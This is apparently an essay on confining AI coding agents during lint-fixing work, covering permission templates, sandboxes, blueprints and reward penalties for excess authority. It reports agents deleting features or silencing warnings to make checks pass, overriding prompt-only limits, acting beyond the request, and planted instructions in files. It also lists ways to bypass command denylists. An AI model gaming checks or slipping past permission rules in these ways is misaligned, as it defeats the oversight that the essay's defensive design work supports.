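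A program scores each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a broad area, and leaving lasting changes. It scores the action before it runs and again from its observed effects, and keeps the higher score. An attempt's score on each dimension is the highest that any of its actions received. Each task has an envelope, a set of scores on these dimensions that is sufficient to complete it. The excess on a dimension is the attempt's score minus the envelope's, or zero if the attempt scored lower.

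Suppose the envelope for a lint-fixing task allowed 0.5 for changing data and 0 for reaching outside. An agent scored 0.3 for changing data and, because it downloaded a package, 0.6 for reaching outside. Its excess would be 0 on the first dimension and 0.6 on the second. It would get no credit for staying below the data limit, so it would have no incentive to make fewer edits than the job required.

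The reward adds up eight terms, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | +0.60 |
| Gathering enough evidence for the answer | +0.20 |
| Correctly handing a task to a person | +0.10 |
| Authority beyond the envelope | −0.20 |
| Too many or repeated actions | −0.05 |
| Severity of actions that the environment blocked | −0.75 |
| Malformed or unsupported actions | −0.05 |
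| Forbidden reads | −0.12 |

The penalty for blocked actions counts a forbidden attempt against the model even when the attempt does no harm. Without this penalty, the program would hide the model's bad choices from training.

Tu and Tu measured safe success, which requires an agent to finish the task with adequate evidence, leave everything in the correct state and never exceed its authority. Over 2,896 attempts at 500 tasks kept out of training, safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this improvement came from greater competence. The success rate including attempts that exceeded their authority rose from 68.92% to 99.27%, which accounts for about 30 of the 34 points. Successful attempts that exceeded their authority were already fairly uncommon in these tasks, and they fell from 132 (4.56% of all attempts) to 23 (0.79%).

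Tu and Tu also reported the best of three training runs. On a subset of 206 tasks, the selected model reached 97.63% safe success and the other two about 86%. Since the subset came from the same 500 tasks used for the final figure, that figure probably overstates the method's performance. The tasks were synthetic, and larger models may respond differently.

On the same subset, removing the instructions about least privilege from the prompt made no difference to the trained model's safe success, which suggests that it had learned to follow them without being told. But the habit carried over poorly to unfamiliar work. On ToolPrivBench, a separate benchmark that tests whether an agent chooses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough, the untrained model did so in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained one in 45.0%. When the prompt told them to avoid unnecessary privilege, the rates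 fell to 41.2% and 37.9%. After further training on 400 tasks, half of them modelled on this kind of choice, the rate was 38.05% without the instruction and 26.65% with it. The instruction was therefore still useful after training, and it lowered the rate by more than it had before.

Tu and Tu still want permission gates and sandboxes around the trained model, because training makes requests for unneeded authority rarer but can't guarantee that they stop. A completed task with full evidence earns a reward of 0.80, and an excess penalty at full weight would reduce this to 0.60, which is still more than a restrained attempt earns if it fails. The training therefore discourages excess authority but still rewards using it when nothing else works. It also doesn't separate dependency changes from other edits. Editing `package.json` and editing a source file both count as changing data, so a lint-fixing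 task would need its own check on which files had changed.

### Using the sentence in a lint-fixing template

The sentence will probably make no difference in most lint-fixing runs, since Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add dependencies. It matters when fixing a warning calls for a package that the project lacks. The locked-file test suggests that many current models would then respect a clear ban that they might otherwise have overridden, but that some would not. The team may also keep using a template after switching to a different model or harness.

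The remaining violations are more serious when they can do damage before anyone reviews the work. If a reviewer reads every patch, an extra line in the manifest wastes only a few minutes. But a malicious install script can run before the review, so a team that needs to rule that out has to block the operation in software. Little research has examined how far such blocks reduce out-of-scope actions on ordinary tasks. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed this question.

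Stating the restriction in the prompt is still worthwhile when a block enforces it. The prompt can also tell the agent to leave any warning it can't fix without a dependency change and list it for a maintainer, which gives the agent an acceptable way to finish the job without silencing the warning.

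## Writing the template: the allowed operations for a lint-fixing task

Besides banning dependency changes, a workable lint-fixing template has to specify which files the agent may read, which it may write, which commands it may run, which network addresses it may reach, how large the change may be and what the run may produce. It also has to specify what happens when the agent needs something the template forbids.

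Read access can usually be broad, because the agent often has to look at the rest of the project to tell whether code is really unused, but it should exclude files that hold credentials. Command rules have to cover flags as well as program names. Oxc's *Automatic fixes* explains that Oxlint, a JavaScript linter, has separate flags for safe fixes, for suggestions that may change the program's behaviour and for fixes that may break it. A rule that allows every command beginning with `oxlint` therefore allows all three kinds of fix. A limit on the size of the change guards against mistakes that nobody predicted, such as the agent reformatting the entire project. A lint-fixing run normally needs to produce only one pull request, so the agent has no reason to push to the main branch or publish a package.

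A template's author can narrow the operations much further. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus et al., 2025) describes a system at Meta that fixed lint warnings in WhatsApp's code. The model received the lines around a warning and returned a rewritten version. It could also request preset actions, which ordinary code then carried out. These included adding an import at the top of the file and adding a dependency to the build file. The second is a dependency change, although in a company-wide repository the dependency may well be another team's code. Because adding a dependency was a separate, named action, a team could have removed it and kept everything else.

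### The permission rule

Some operations should be off limits to every agent in an organisation, and a single task often needs less than its template offers. Three sets of permissions therefore apply to each run. The ceiling, C, contains the operations that the organisation allows any agent to perform. The template, T, contains those allowed for this kind of job. The task, J, contains those that fit the individual job, such as edits to the twelve files in which the linter found something. There is also a list of prohibitions, P. The harness allows an operation o only if

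o ∈ C and o ∈ T and o ∈ J and o ∉ P

Under this rule, a task can narrow its template but never widen it. If somebody writes "add any packages you need" in the task description, the agent still can't install one, because the template doesn't include that operation.

Although the harness already refuses anything outside the three sets, the prohibitions matter when an allowed pattern covers more than its author intended. For example, `src/**/*.js` matches every file under `src` whose name ends in `.js`, including a new file called `src/eslint.config.js`. According to its manual, ESLint automatically looks for files named `eslint.config.js`, and a configuration file applies to a directory and all its subdirectories. An agent might therefore be able to switch off rules for the whole source folder without editing anything outside it. Prohibiting files of that name in any folder prevents this.

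Products combine their rules differently. In the code editor Zed, a deny rule still blocks an action when the user has set everything else to run automatically, as Zed's *Tool Permissions* explains. In Docker's agent software, an agent's author can require confirmation before an action, but the mode the user picks overrides this requirement. Docker describes such rules as advisory, so a template author shouldn't rely on them as limits.

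### Allowlists, denylists and new kinds of file

An allowlist permits only the operations it lists, while a denylist permits everything except those it lists. The difference matters most for operations the template's author didn't know about, because a denylist allows them by default.

ESLint shows how a denylist can become outdated. Older versions kept their settings in files whose names began with `.eslintrc`, or in a field of `package.json`, and newer ones use `eslint.config.js`. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a command added in April 2025, `eslint --suppress-all`, that records existing violations in `eslint-suppressions.json` so that later runs don't report them. A denylist from 2024 could have protected every configuration file then in use and still allowed an agent to create this one. Adding the new name might not be enough either, since programs that call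 ESLint can now choose the file's path (ESLint, 2026).

An allowlist limited to JavaScript files under `src` would have blocked the suppressions file from the start. Mistakes in an allowlist block legitimate edits. If the project moves from JavaScript to TypeScript, the agent can't edit the new files, and the job fails until someone updates the list. The team will notice that failure, whereas a denylist that permits too much may go unnoticed for months. But an allowlist is only safer if its entries are narrow. An entry that permits any command beginning with `eslint` also permits `eslint --suppress-all`.

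Narrow entries can be frustrating enough that people abandon them. The software project CleverAgents has a lint fixer for the coding agent OpenCode that may edit any file and run any shell command, so it could install packages or rewrite the linter's settings. A commit message shown with *ca-bug-hunter*, another agent in the same repository, explains why 17 agent files were changed to allow every command. They had allowed only a few simple patterns, and agents failed when they joined commands into a pipeline because the pipeline as a whole matched none of them. Zed handles this problem by splitting a chained command and checking each part. Apache Magpie's *sandbox-lint*, which checks coding agents' permission settings, rejects an OpenCode policy that allows shell commands by default.

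### A template for the forty warnings

In the invented example, all forty warnings could be fixed within the source code. Suppose instead that one can't. ESLint can fix 31 of them automatically, mostly quotation marks and spacing. Another eight need judgement. One of these is the line `const saved = saveOrder(order)`, where nothing reads `saved`. Deleting the whole line would clear the warning but stop the program from saving orders, so the agent has to remove the variable and keep the call. The last warning is for a phantom dependency, an import of the undeclared package `semver`. A good run fixes the other 39 and leaves this one to a maintainer.

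The invented template for this job might look as follows.

```yaml
template: fix-lint
read:
  - every file in the repository except .env*
write:
  - src/**/*.js      # existing files only; no deleting or renaming
commands:            # exact text, with no extra flags
  - npm ci
  - npm run lint
  - npm run lint:fix
  - npm test
network:
  - the npm registry, only while npm ci runs
size:
  - at most 25 files and 200 changed lines
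outputs:
  - one pull request that lists any unresolved warnings
never:
  - edit package.json, package-lock.json, .npmrc
    or eslint.config.* in any folder
  - add a comment that configures or silences the linter
when_blocked:
  - leave the warning in place, list it with the reason,
    and continue with the others
```

Some of these lines depend on each other. `npm run lint` runs whatever command `package.json` records under that name, so allowing it is safe only while the agent can't edit `package.json`. `npm test` leaves a bigger gap because it executes the project's code, which the agent can change. An agent could write a source file that starts `npm install` and then run the tests. The limits on files and network access therefore have to cover every program that an allowed command starts.

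The individual task lists the forty findings, with the file and rule for each. A vaguer request can lead to needless edits. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked Claude Code to review five pull requests that contained no defects and fix any problems. The agent changed the code in all 25 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, and in 16 of 25 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When Wynter instead told the agent to fix whatever an external checker reported, and the checker reported nothing, the agent left the code alone every time. The two instructions differed in wording as well as in the information they gave, so the list of findings may not fully explain the result.

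Six operations show how the template works. The middle column gives the result if the harness looks only at file paths and command text.

| Operation | Path and command rules alone | Full template |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an unused variable from `src/cart.js` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run `npm run lint` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run `npm install semver` | Refused | Refused |
| Turn off a rule in `eslint.config.js` | Refused | Refused |
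| Add a comment to `src/cart.js` that silences a warning | Allowed | Refused |
| Edit `test/cart.test.js` | Refused | Refused |

The template blocks edits to tests so that the agent can't adjust a test to accept a change it made by mistake, such as the deleted call to `saveOrder`. If the test files had lint warnings too, a separate run could fix them under a template that allows edits to tests but not to the source code, so the agent would never change both in the same run.

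### Silenced warnings

ESLint takes instructions from comments in source files as well as from configuration files. A comment such as `// eslint-disable-next-line` hides whatever the linter would report on the following line. An agent can add this comment with the same tool and in the same file as a genuine fix, so a rule about paths can't block one without blocking the other. The harness or a later check has to inspect the text the agent adds.

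Comparing lint reports that ignore configuration comments is more reliable than searching the patch for `eslint-disable`, because a comment can also change a rule's level, for example by setting it to `"off"`. ESLint can ignore these comments through its `noInlineConfig` setting. Suppose the invented project already contains comments that hide 12 older warnings, so the linter reports 52 warnings before the run when it ignores comments. If the agent fixes 39 of the 40 visible warnings, that count falls to 13. If the agent fixes only the 31 easy ones and silences the eight that need judgement, an ordinary lint report shows one warning, but the report that ignores comments shows 21.

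A team could also use ESLint Community's *eslint-plugin-eslint-comments*, which adds lint rules for these comments. A maintainer would have to install it beforehand because it is a new dependency.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents silence lint warnings instead of fixing them. The nearest evidence comes from Wynter's main experiment, in which Claude Code tried to repair planted violations of project rules, such as an import that the project's architecture forbade, in 25 pull requests, five times with each model. Without a checker, agents removed the new feature along with the violation in 13 of 125 runs with Haiku, 31 of 125 with Sonnet and 44 of 125 with Fable, the largest model. They usually did this by deleting a file that the pull request had added. A test that checked only whether the violation was gone would have counted all of these runs as successes.

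Agents still removed features when a checker told them exactly where the violations were. They did so in 19, 29 and 17 runs respectively when the checker ignored deletions, and in 7, 2 and 0 once it also reported deleted files. Wynter's company sells the checker, and broken architecture rules are usually harder to fix than lint warnings, so the rates may not apply to lint fixing. But the agents did clear findings through edits that no path rule would stop. A ban on deleting files would have prevented many, but not all, of these cases. In 21 of the 202 Python repairs that Wynter examined more closely, the agent kept the file and deleted the new behaviour inside it.

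Blocking one kind of edit can also lead an agent to try another. In one example from *Mid-Harness* (2026), a TypeScript error made a project's tests fail, and the agent wasn't allowed to modify the test files. The proposed fixes changed the test configuration to suppress the error. A model that scored these fixes gave 9 to the one whose setting would have hidden the error and 3 to one whose setting wouldn't have worked. A template that locks the tests should therefore lock their configuration too.

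Silencing a warning is sometimes right, because linters raise false alarms. ESLint advises developers to disable a rule inline only for a clear and valid reason, and to record it in the comment. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is genuine, then fixes or suppresses it. To suppress a warning, the agent gets fewer tools and is told to prefer a comment that covers only one line, since a wider one could hide future warnings. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents that add types to old JavaScript code insert a suppression comment when they can't clear an error without changing the program's behaviour. If the error points to a real bug, they mark it for a person to review.

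A template could copy this by allowing, for example, two silencing comments per run, each with a reason that the agent repeats in the pull request. The invented template bans them because the agent can already leave a warning in place and report it. If the linter produces many false alarms, maintainers would have a long list of reported warnings to sort through, and a small allowance would probably work better.

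### The dependency-update template

A template for updating dependencies is close to a mirror image of the one for lint fixing.

| Part | Lint fixing | Dependency update |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent may write | Source files | `package.json` and `package-lock.json` |
| Packages it may install | The versions already in the lockfile | Also the package and version named in the task |
| Size limit | Files and lines changed | Number of packages whose version changes |
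| When blocked | Leave the warning and list it | Stop and report which tests fail |

Both let the agent read most of the project and run the tests, but not edit the tests or the linter's configuration.

A single "maintenance" template for both routine jobs would be easier to look after than two, but it would need the permissions of both. Every lint-fixing run could then install packages, and every update could rewrite source code. In the invented example, the agent could clear the fortieth warning by declaring `semver` at a version it chose itself. An instruction to install a package, planted in a source file, might also work during a lint-fixing run.

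Another weakness of the combined template is that it lets an agent add a package and write the code that calls it in the same patch. Under separate templates, the lint fixer can't add the package and the updater can't write the code, so putting a new dependency into use takes two tasks.

The separation is a burden when an update requires changes to the source code, as major version upgrades often do, because the updater has to stop and report the failing tests. A team that upgrades often could write another template that allows both kinds of edit for one named package, and use it only for those jobs. Routine lint fixing would keep its narrow permissions.

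### Where the lists come from

The easiest way to start is to collect the project's merged pull requests that only fixed lint warnings, and note the size of each and which files it changed. If 48 out of 50 changed nothing outside `src`, that folder is a sensible write list, and someone can look at the other two individually. The history doesn't show which files the developers read, though, and it includes their bad habits. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false alarms account for only a small share of the warnings that developers suppress, and that many suppressions add technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder). A list copied from past patches would probably permit comments that suppress warnings.

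Writing the rules by hand avoids this but takes expertise. At WhatsApp, each new type of problem required a hand-written template and detailed knowledge of the system, and Mao and colleagues report that few people outside their team took this on. The proportion of unedited AI patches that engineers merged also ranged from 9% to 100% across eleven types of warning. Part of this variation came from the reviewers, since patches did better when a dedicated team reviewed them. Still, a range this wide suggests that "lint fixing" may be too broad for one template, and that a team should begin with the lint rules that agents handle well.

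A team can also start with a generous list and audit it for permissions that the tasks don't need. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an audit for Agent Skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of request. One real skill records and graphs a user's work sessions. It also instructs the agent to send the report to a Telegram account and collect identifying details about the computer, neither of which is necessary when the user only asks for last week's graph.

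For an action a and a user's request p, Wu and colleagues define excess privilege as

over-privileged(a, p) = sensitive(a) and (not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p))

SkillScope looks for over-privileged actions among a skill's sensitive ones, which include reading private data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes. It turns the skill's instructions and scripts into a graph that shows how each action leads to others. A language model picks out actions that don't seem to fit the skill's declared purpose. SkillScope then traces the paths that reach each of these actions and writes a realistic user request for each path. It runs every request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed. The action was unnecessary if the second run still takes the essential steps and achieves the user's goal. A model judges this, and also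 whether the request authorised the action.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 skills that human annotators had labelled, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. It also flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, about 10%, as over-privileged. A manual check of a sample of those confirmed roughly 94%.

Removing the offending actions outright left agents able to complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that one request doesn't need may be essential to another. SkillScope instead attaches a condition, so that the agent performs the action only when the request calls for it. With these conditions, agents completed all 249 tasks, and over-privileged actions fell from 472 instances to 54. But the conditions are partly text in the skill's instruction file, and Wu and colleagues found that agents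 sometimes overlooked them among the other instructions. The conditions are a form of stated scope, so a harness would still have to enforce the limit.

A team could apply the same replay test to a template by rerunning twenty old lint-fixing tasks without one of the permissions, and dropping that permission if the results were just as good. Removing a permission outright is less risky than removing a skill, because all the tasks are of the same kind. With a combined maintenance template, the team would keep the permission to install new packages, since the update tasks need it. The test can't reveal permissions that the template lacks, so the team would also have to read the agents' reports of what blocked them.

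## Blueprints: fixing the order of steps in code

The rules in the lint-fixing template limit what the agent may do, but they don't make it run the automatic fixer first or rerun the linter after its last edit. A team can ask for both in the prompt, and the model will usually comply. If the team wants these steps to happen on every run, it can write them as ordinary code instead of leaving them to the model.

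### Workflows, agents and blueprints

In a workflow, a programmer lays out the steps in advance as a graph. Each node does one narrow part of the job, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. A model may do the work inside a node, but it can't add steps to the graph. An agent instead chooses each step during the run, after seeing the result of the last one.

Stripe's *Minions*, a pair of posts from February 2026 about the company's in-house coding agents, called minions, describes blueprints, which mix fixed code with agent steps. In the minions' blueprint, nodes such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes" run without a model. "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures" are agent nodes, where the model has wide latitude to decide what to do.

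Stripe reasons that engineers can foresee some decisions, such as linting the changes at the end of every run. Leaving such a decision to a model uses tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) and gives the model another chance to make a mistake. A blueprint can also give each agent node its own tools, instructions and part of the earlier conversation. For instance, a node that repairs failing tests could get the test output without the discussion that led to the task. Some teams at Stripe have written their own blueprints for code migrations that were too tricky for a script alone.

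### From a Slack message to a pull request

An engineer usually starts a minion by tagging it in a Slack thread. Before the model begins, fixed code follows promising links in the thread to collect background. The minion is a modified version of goose, an open-source coding agent from the company Block. It works on a devbox, the same type of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use.

Once the agent has made its changes, the blueprint runs selected linters, repeating that step if necessary, and pushes the branch. CI then picks the relevant tests from over three million. Code applies automatic fixes for the failing tests that have them, and an agent node gets one attempt to repair the rest. The blueprint pushes again, and after this second CI run the branch goes back to the engineer.

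Stripe stops there because CI runs take time and money, and it expects diminishing returns from further rounds. Code counts the rounds, so the agent can't exceed the limit, as agents have done when the limit was stated only in a prompt.

Stripe reports that its engineers review and merge over 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by minions. Its first post put the figure at over 1,000, and Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory* dates the two posts ten days apart. Stripe clearly uses the design heavily, but these figures don't show how well it works, because Stripe doesn't report how many runs engineers abandoned, how often agents did something nobody asked for, or how the same agents would perform without the fixed steps.

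### The forty warnings in a blueprint

A blueprint for the invented lint-fixing task could have seven steps, only one of which uses a model.

| Step | Carried out by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages with `npm ci` | Fixed code | The versions in the lockfile |
| Run the linter | Fixed code | 40 warnings |
| Run the linter's automatic fixer | Fixed code | 31 fewer warnings |
| Run the linter again and pass on its report | Fixed code | 9 warnings for the agent |
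| Fix the remaining warnings | Agent | 8 fixes, and a note about the `semver` import |
| Run the linter and the tests | Fixed code | 1 warning, no failing tests |
| Push the branch and open a pull request | Fixed code | A patch for review, with the note |

The fixer handles quotation marks and spacing the same way every time and uses no tokens. Code can also commit the fixer's edits separately, so a reviewer can skim them and read the agent's eight fixes closely.

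Under this arrangement, the agent no longer installs packages, runs the fixer or opens the pull request, so the template can remove `npm ci`, `npm run lint:fix` and npm registry access from the agent's permissions. The agent would still need the linter and the tests to check its work.

If the final checks fail, code can return the output to the agent for another attempt, as Stripe does. But a blueprint that required a clean lint report would reject the right outcome here, which is to leave the `semver` import for a maintainer. It would also encourage the agent to silence the warning or add the package. A better condition for success would accept a remaining warning if the agent has listed it with a reason.

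### What a fixed order guarantees

This blueprint guarantees that the linter runs before and after the agent's edits, and that the push happens only after the tests pass. It doesn't limit what the agent does while fixing the nine warnings. Suppose the agent runs `npm install semver` and no permission rule stops it. The command changes the manifest and the lockfile, the last warning disappears, the tests pass, and the blueprint's push step pushes the new dependency along with the lint fixes. The lint report would show fewer warnings than after a correct run.

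Even the fixed steps depend partly on files that the agent may be able to edit. An agent with write access to `package.json` could replace the command behind `npm run lint` with one that does nothing, and the lint step would still run and pass. The test step runs code that the agent has just written, so if the tests have access to the credentials for pushing, the agent's code does too. The blueprint's author therefore has to protect the files that define the fixed steps and keep credentials away from any step that runs the agent's code.

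Stripe's blueprints mainly control the order of work rather than the agents' permissions. Stripe runs its agents with full permissions and no confirmation prompts. It considers this safe because each devbox is isolated, with no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary network destinations, so a mistake should affect only that machine. Stripe also limits the agents' tools. Its internal server, Toolshed, offers nearly 500 tools for company systems and outside services, but agents get a small subset by default, and engineers can add more. A separate security framework is meant to stop agents from using their tools destructively, though Stripe doesn't explain how it works.

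Neither post describes a ban on dependency changes for particular types of task. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* lists dependency upgrades among the jobs that minions do best, according to Stripe's engineers. Blueprints can restrict the tools in each agent node, so a team at Stripe could presumably write a lint-fixing blueprint that bans dependency changes. Without such a ban, the isolated machine limits the harm a malicious install script can do, but a changed lockfile still leaves the machine as part of the branch, and a reviewer has to notice it.

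### Other systems with fixed steps

Shopify's *Introducing Roast* describes the closest real counterpart to the lint example, a workflow called Boba that adds type annotations to the company's Ruby test files. Code first cleans up the file, switches on strict type checking and runs the automatic corrector of Sorbet, a type checker for Ruby. A coding agent then gets only the issues that remain. Shopify built Roast, the open-source tool that runs such workflows, after finding that agents did poorly when they worked freely across millions of lines of code. *Introducing Roast* gives one successfully typed file as an example but no success rate.

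Sam Schmidt, whom Shopify quotes, uses AI steps as placeholders and replaces them with code once the problem is clearer. Similarly, if a lint-fixing team's agent always removes unused imports the same way, the team can write a fixer for them and leave fewer warnings to the model. But the remaining agent steps may still have broad permissions. In the current version of Roast, agent steps run Claude Code or a similar agent with full access to the filesystem.

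Spotify combines fixed steps with a much more restricted agent. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), the agent can read the relevant code, edit files and call a "verify" tool, which runs formatters, linters and tests. Code, rather than the agent, selects these checks based on the project's contents. It runs them again before opening a pull request, and doesn't open one if any check fails. The agent's git tool can't push, and its shell accepts only commands on a strict allowlist. Spotify restricted the agent mainly to make it predictable and regards the added security as a secondary benefit. Even so, some agents tried, without being asked, to refactor code or disable unreliable tests, both of which require only permission to edit files.

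Spotify had earlier tried a more rigid loop. Users specified every file in scope, and the agent had ten turns per session and up to three retries to make the tests pass. This worked for small edits such as changing a configuration setting. But the agent often ran out of turns on changes that spread through the code, such as altering a method and every place that calls it, and users found it hard to choose the right files. Spotify switched to Claude Code, which needed less exact instructions. Most lint warnings call for small edits in files the linter has already identified, so the rigid loop might have suited them. Spotify hadn't measured this systematically and said it was still working mostly by intuition.

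In goose, the agent that Stripe modified, a reusable template called a recipe can limit the tools while leaving most of the order of steps to the model. The *Recipe Reference Guide* describes a recipe as a file of instructions and settings. If the recipe lists extensions (sets of tools), the agent gets only those, and the author can limit each one to particular tools. A recipe can also call smaller recipes, but in an example from goose, the model chooses between them by following a rule in the instructions, so it could choose wrongly.

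A goose recipe can include fixed checks too. After the agent finishes, code runs shell commands and restarts the agent if any of them fails. The restart clears the agent's conversation, but its edits remain unless the recipe's author supplies a clean-up command. A stray change to `package.json` from a failed attempt could therefore remain in the next one.

A model can also write the sequence itself. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes dynamic workflows, a feature of Claude Code in which Claude writes a script that coordinates many subagents. The script controls the loops and branches, and users can save it to run again. According to Anthropic's manual, the subagents still follow the user's permission rules, so the script doesn't change what they may do. Unless a person reads the script, nobody has confirmed that it includes the steps the team requires.

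### Giving each step its own tools

The plan-then-execute pattern ties permissions to the order of steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner, usually a capable model, that writes the full list of steps before the agent reads any outside data. An executor, which may be a smaller model or ordinary code, then carries out the steps one at a time with only the tools the current step needs. In one example, the agent must calculate a total cost and then email it. During the calculation it has a calculator but no email tool, so a planted instruction can't make it send a message at that point.

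Fixing the plan early also stops text the agent reads later from adding steps, but that text can still corrupt the data passed between steps. If the plan is to summarise a company report from the web and email it to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can put malicious content in the email. The plan may also turn out to be wrong. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner revise it, but a planner that has seen earlier results may have read instructions planted in them.

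A lint-fixing blueprint doesn't need a planner, because its author has already written the plan. It could still give each step separate tools. The installation step would have access to the npm registry, the editing step would have the source files but no network, and only the last step would have the credentials for pushing. An instruction hidden in a source file might still lead the agent to write bad code, but the agent couldn't download a package while editing.

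Steps are easiest to keep separate when each tool does only one thing, as a calculator does. But a coding agent's shell can install packages, edit files and contact servers, so an editing step with an unrestricted shell can do most of what the blueprint assigns to other steps.

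## Restricting tools, commands, files and network during the run

Suppose the model requests the command `npm install semver` to clear the fortieth warning. A team can stop this tool call in four places. The harness can leave out the shell tool, a permission rule can block the command, the operating system can prevent npm from changing `package.json`, and the network can block the connection to the npm registry.

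### Withholding the shell

In Claude Code, a user can remove access to the shell by adding `Bash` to the list of denied tools. According to Anthropic, Claude then never sees the tool. A deny rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls.

Each Claude Code subagent can have its own set of tools, so a team could define a lint-fixing subagent that can read, search and edit files but can't run shell commands. The main agent would need the same restriction, or it could run an install command itself.

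An agent without a shell can't run the linter or the tests. Fixed code can run them and return the results, as Spotify's "verify" tool does. A team that wants the agent to run its own commands has to keep the shell and restrict which commands it accepts.

### Refusing the command

Claude Code has three lists of permission rules. Commands on the allow list run without approval, those on the ask list wait for a person to confirm, and those on the deny list never run. In that format, part of the lint-fixing template might look like this:

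```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "dontAsk",
    "allow": [
      "Edit(src/**)",
      "Bash(npm run lint)",
      "Bash(npm test)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(npm install *)",
      "Edit(package.json)",
      "Edit(package-lock.json)",
      "Edit(.npmrc)",
      "Edit(eslint.config.*)"
    ]
  }
}
```

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. It refuses `npm install semver`, and also refuses a longer command that runs the tests and then installs the package, because it checks each part separately.

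Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is useful for unattended runs. In the usual manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any command that matches no rule, and nobody may be there to answer. In `dontAsk` mode it refuses the command, so the allow rules work as an allowlist, although a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat` can run without a rule.

In Claude Code, a specific allow rule can't override a broader deny rule. If the template denied `Bash(npm *)`, `npm test` would stay blocked even if another rule allowed it. Docker's *Permissions*, OpenAI's *Permissions* and Apache Magpie's notes on OpenCode and Amazon's Kiro describe products that resolve conflicts between rules differently.

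| Product | How it settles conflicting rules |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow |
| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask |
| OpenCode | The last matching rule decides |
| Kiro | Deny before allow |
| Codex, for files | The more specific path decides; for the same path, deny beats write and write beats read |

Suppose one rule in a template requires confirmation before any npm command and another allows `npm test`. Claude Code would ask before running the tests, Docker's agent would run them, and OpenCode's response would depend on which rule came last. A team that moves a template to another product therefore has to retest it.

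Codex uses command rules mainly for exceptions to its sandbox. According to OpenAI, a rule can allow, prompt for or forbid running commands with a given prefix outside the sandbox. A separate setting determines whether Codex may ask for an exception. With `on-request`, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and with `never`, it doesn't ask. The `never` setting suits unattended runs, but only with the sandbox on, because OpenAI defines full access as `never` combined with no sandbox.

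### Command text and effects

Permission rules for the shell compare text, so an agent can get around them by calling a program by another name, putting an option in an unexpected place or writing a script that starts the program. The text of an allowed command also shows little about what the command will do. For example, `npm test` could check a calculation or start an installation, depending on the tests.

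Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a study that tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An allowlist of exact commands is harder to bypass because the harness blocks any form that isn't listed, but allowed programs can still start other programs.

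Restricting file writes and network connections avoids much of this difficulty. npm has to write to `package.json` to record a new dependency there and open a connection to download a package it doesn't already have, however the agent words the command. The operating system can refuse either operation without interpreting the command.

Text rules are still useful alongside these limits because they can distinguish commands that have similar effects at the operating system level. For example, Oxlint's safe and dangerous fixes both write to source files.

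### Refusing the write

Claude Code includes a sandbox for shell commands and every process they start. It restricts them through the operating system, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and doesn't run on native Windows. The sandbox is off by default. When on, it still lets commands write anywhere in the project folder, including to `package.json`. The template's `Edit` deny rules block writes to that file because Claude Code merges them into the sandbox's limits. If a test script then runs `npm install semver`, npm gets an error when it tries to save the new dependency.

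Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives this configuration for organisations that want to require the sandbox:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Without `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code runs commands unprotected if the sandbox can't start. The last line turns off a feature that lets Claude retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. With that feature on, an allow rule also approves the retry, so a template that allows `npm test` would let Claude rerun blocked tests outside the sandbox without a prompt.

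Turning on the sandbox can also loosen the command rules. By default, Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands automatically, even in `dontAsk` mode, so the agent could run commands that aren't on the template's short list. Deny rules still apply. To allow only the listed commands, a team has to set `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to `false`.

The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's file-editing tools or outside tool servers, so the template also needs the `Edit` rules. For this reason, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes another option, a program that puts the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox. That process still needs to connect to the model, so its network access can't be completely blocked.

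Codex has broad sandbox modes, such as `workspace-write`, which lets commands change files in the project, and `danger-full-access`, which removes the limits. OpenAI is also testing permission profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules. Adapted from OpenAI's examples, a profile for lint fixing could be:

```toml
default_permissions = "lint-fix"

[permissions.lint-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

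[permissions.lint-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"

[permissions.lint-fix.network]
enabled = false
```

This makes everything in the project read-only except `src`, so it protects the manifest, the lockfile, the linter's configuration and the installed packages without naming them. Write access to `src` also allows creating, renaming and deleting files, whereas the invented template allows only edits to existing ones.

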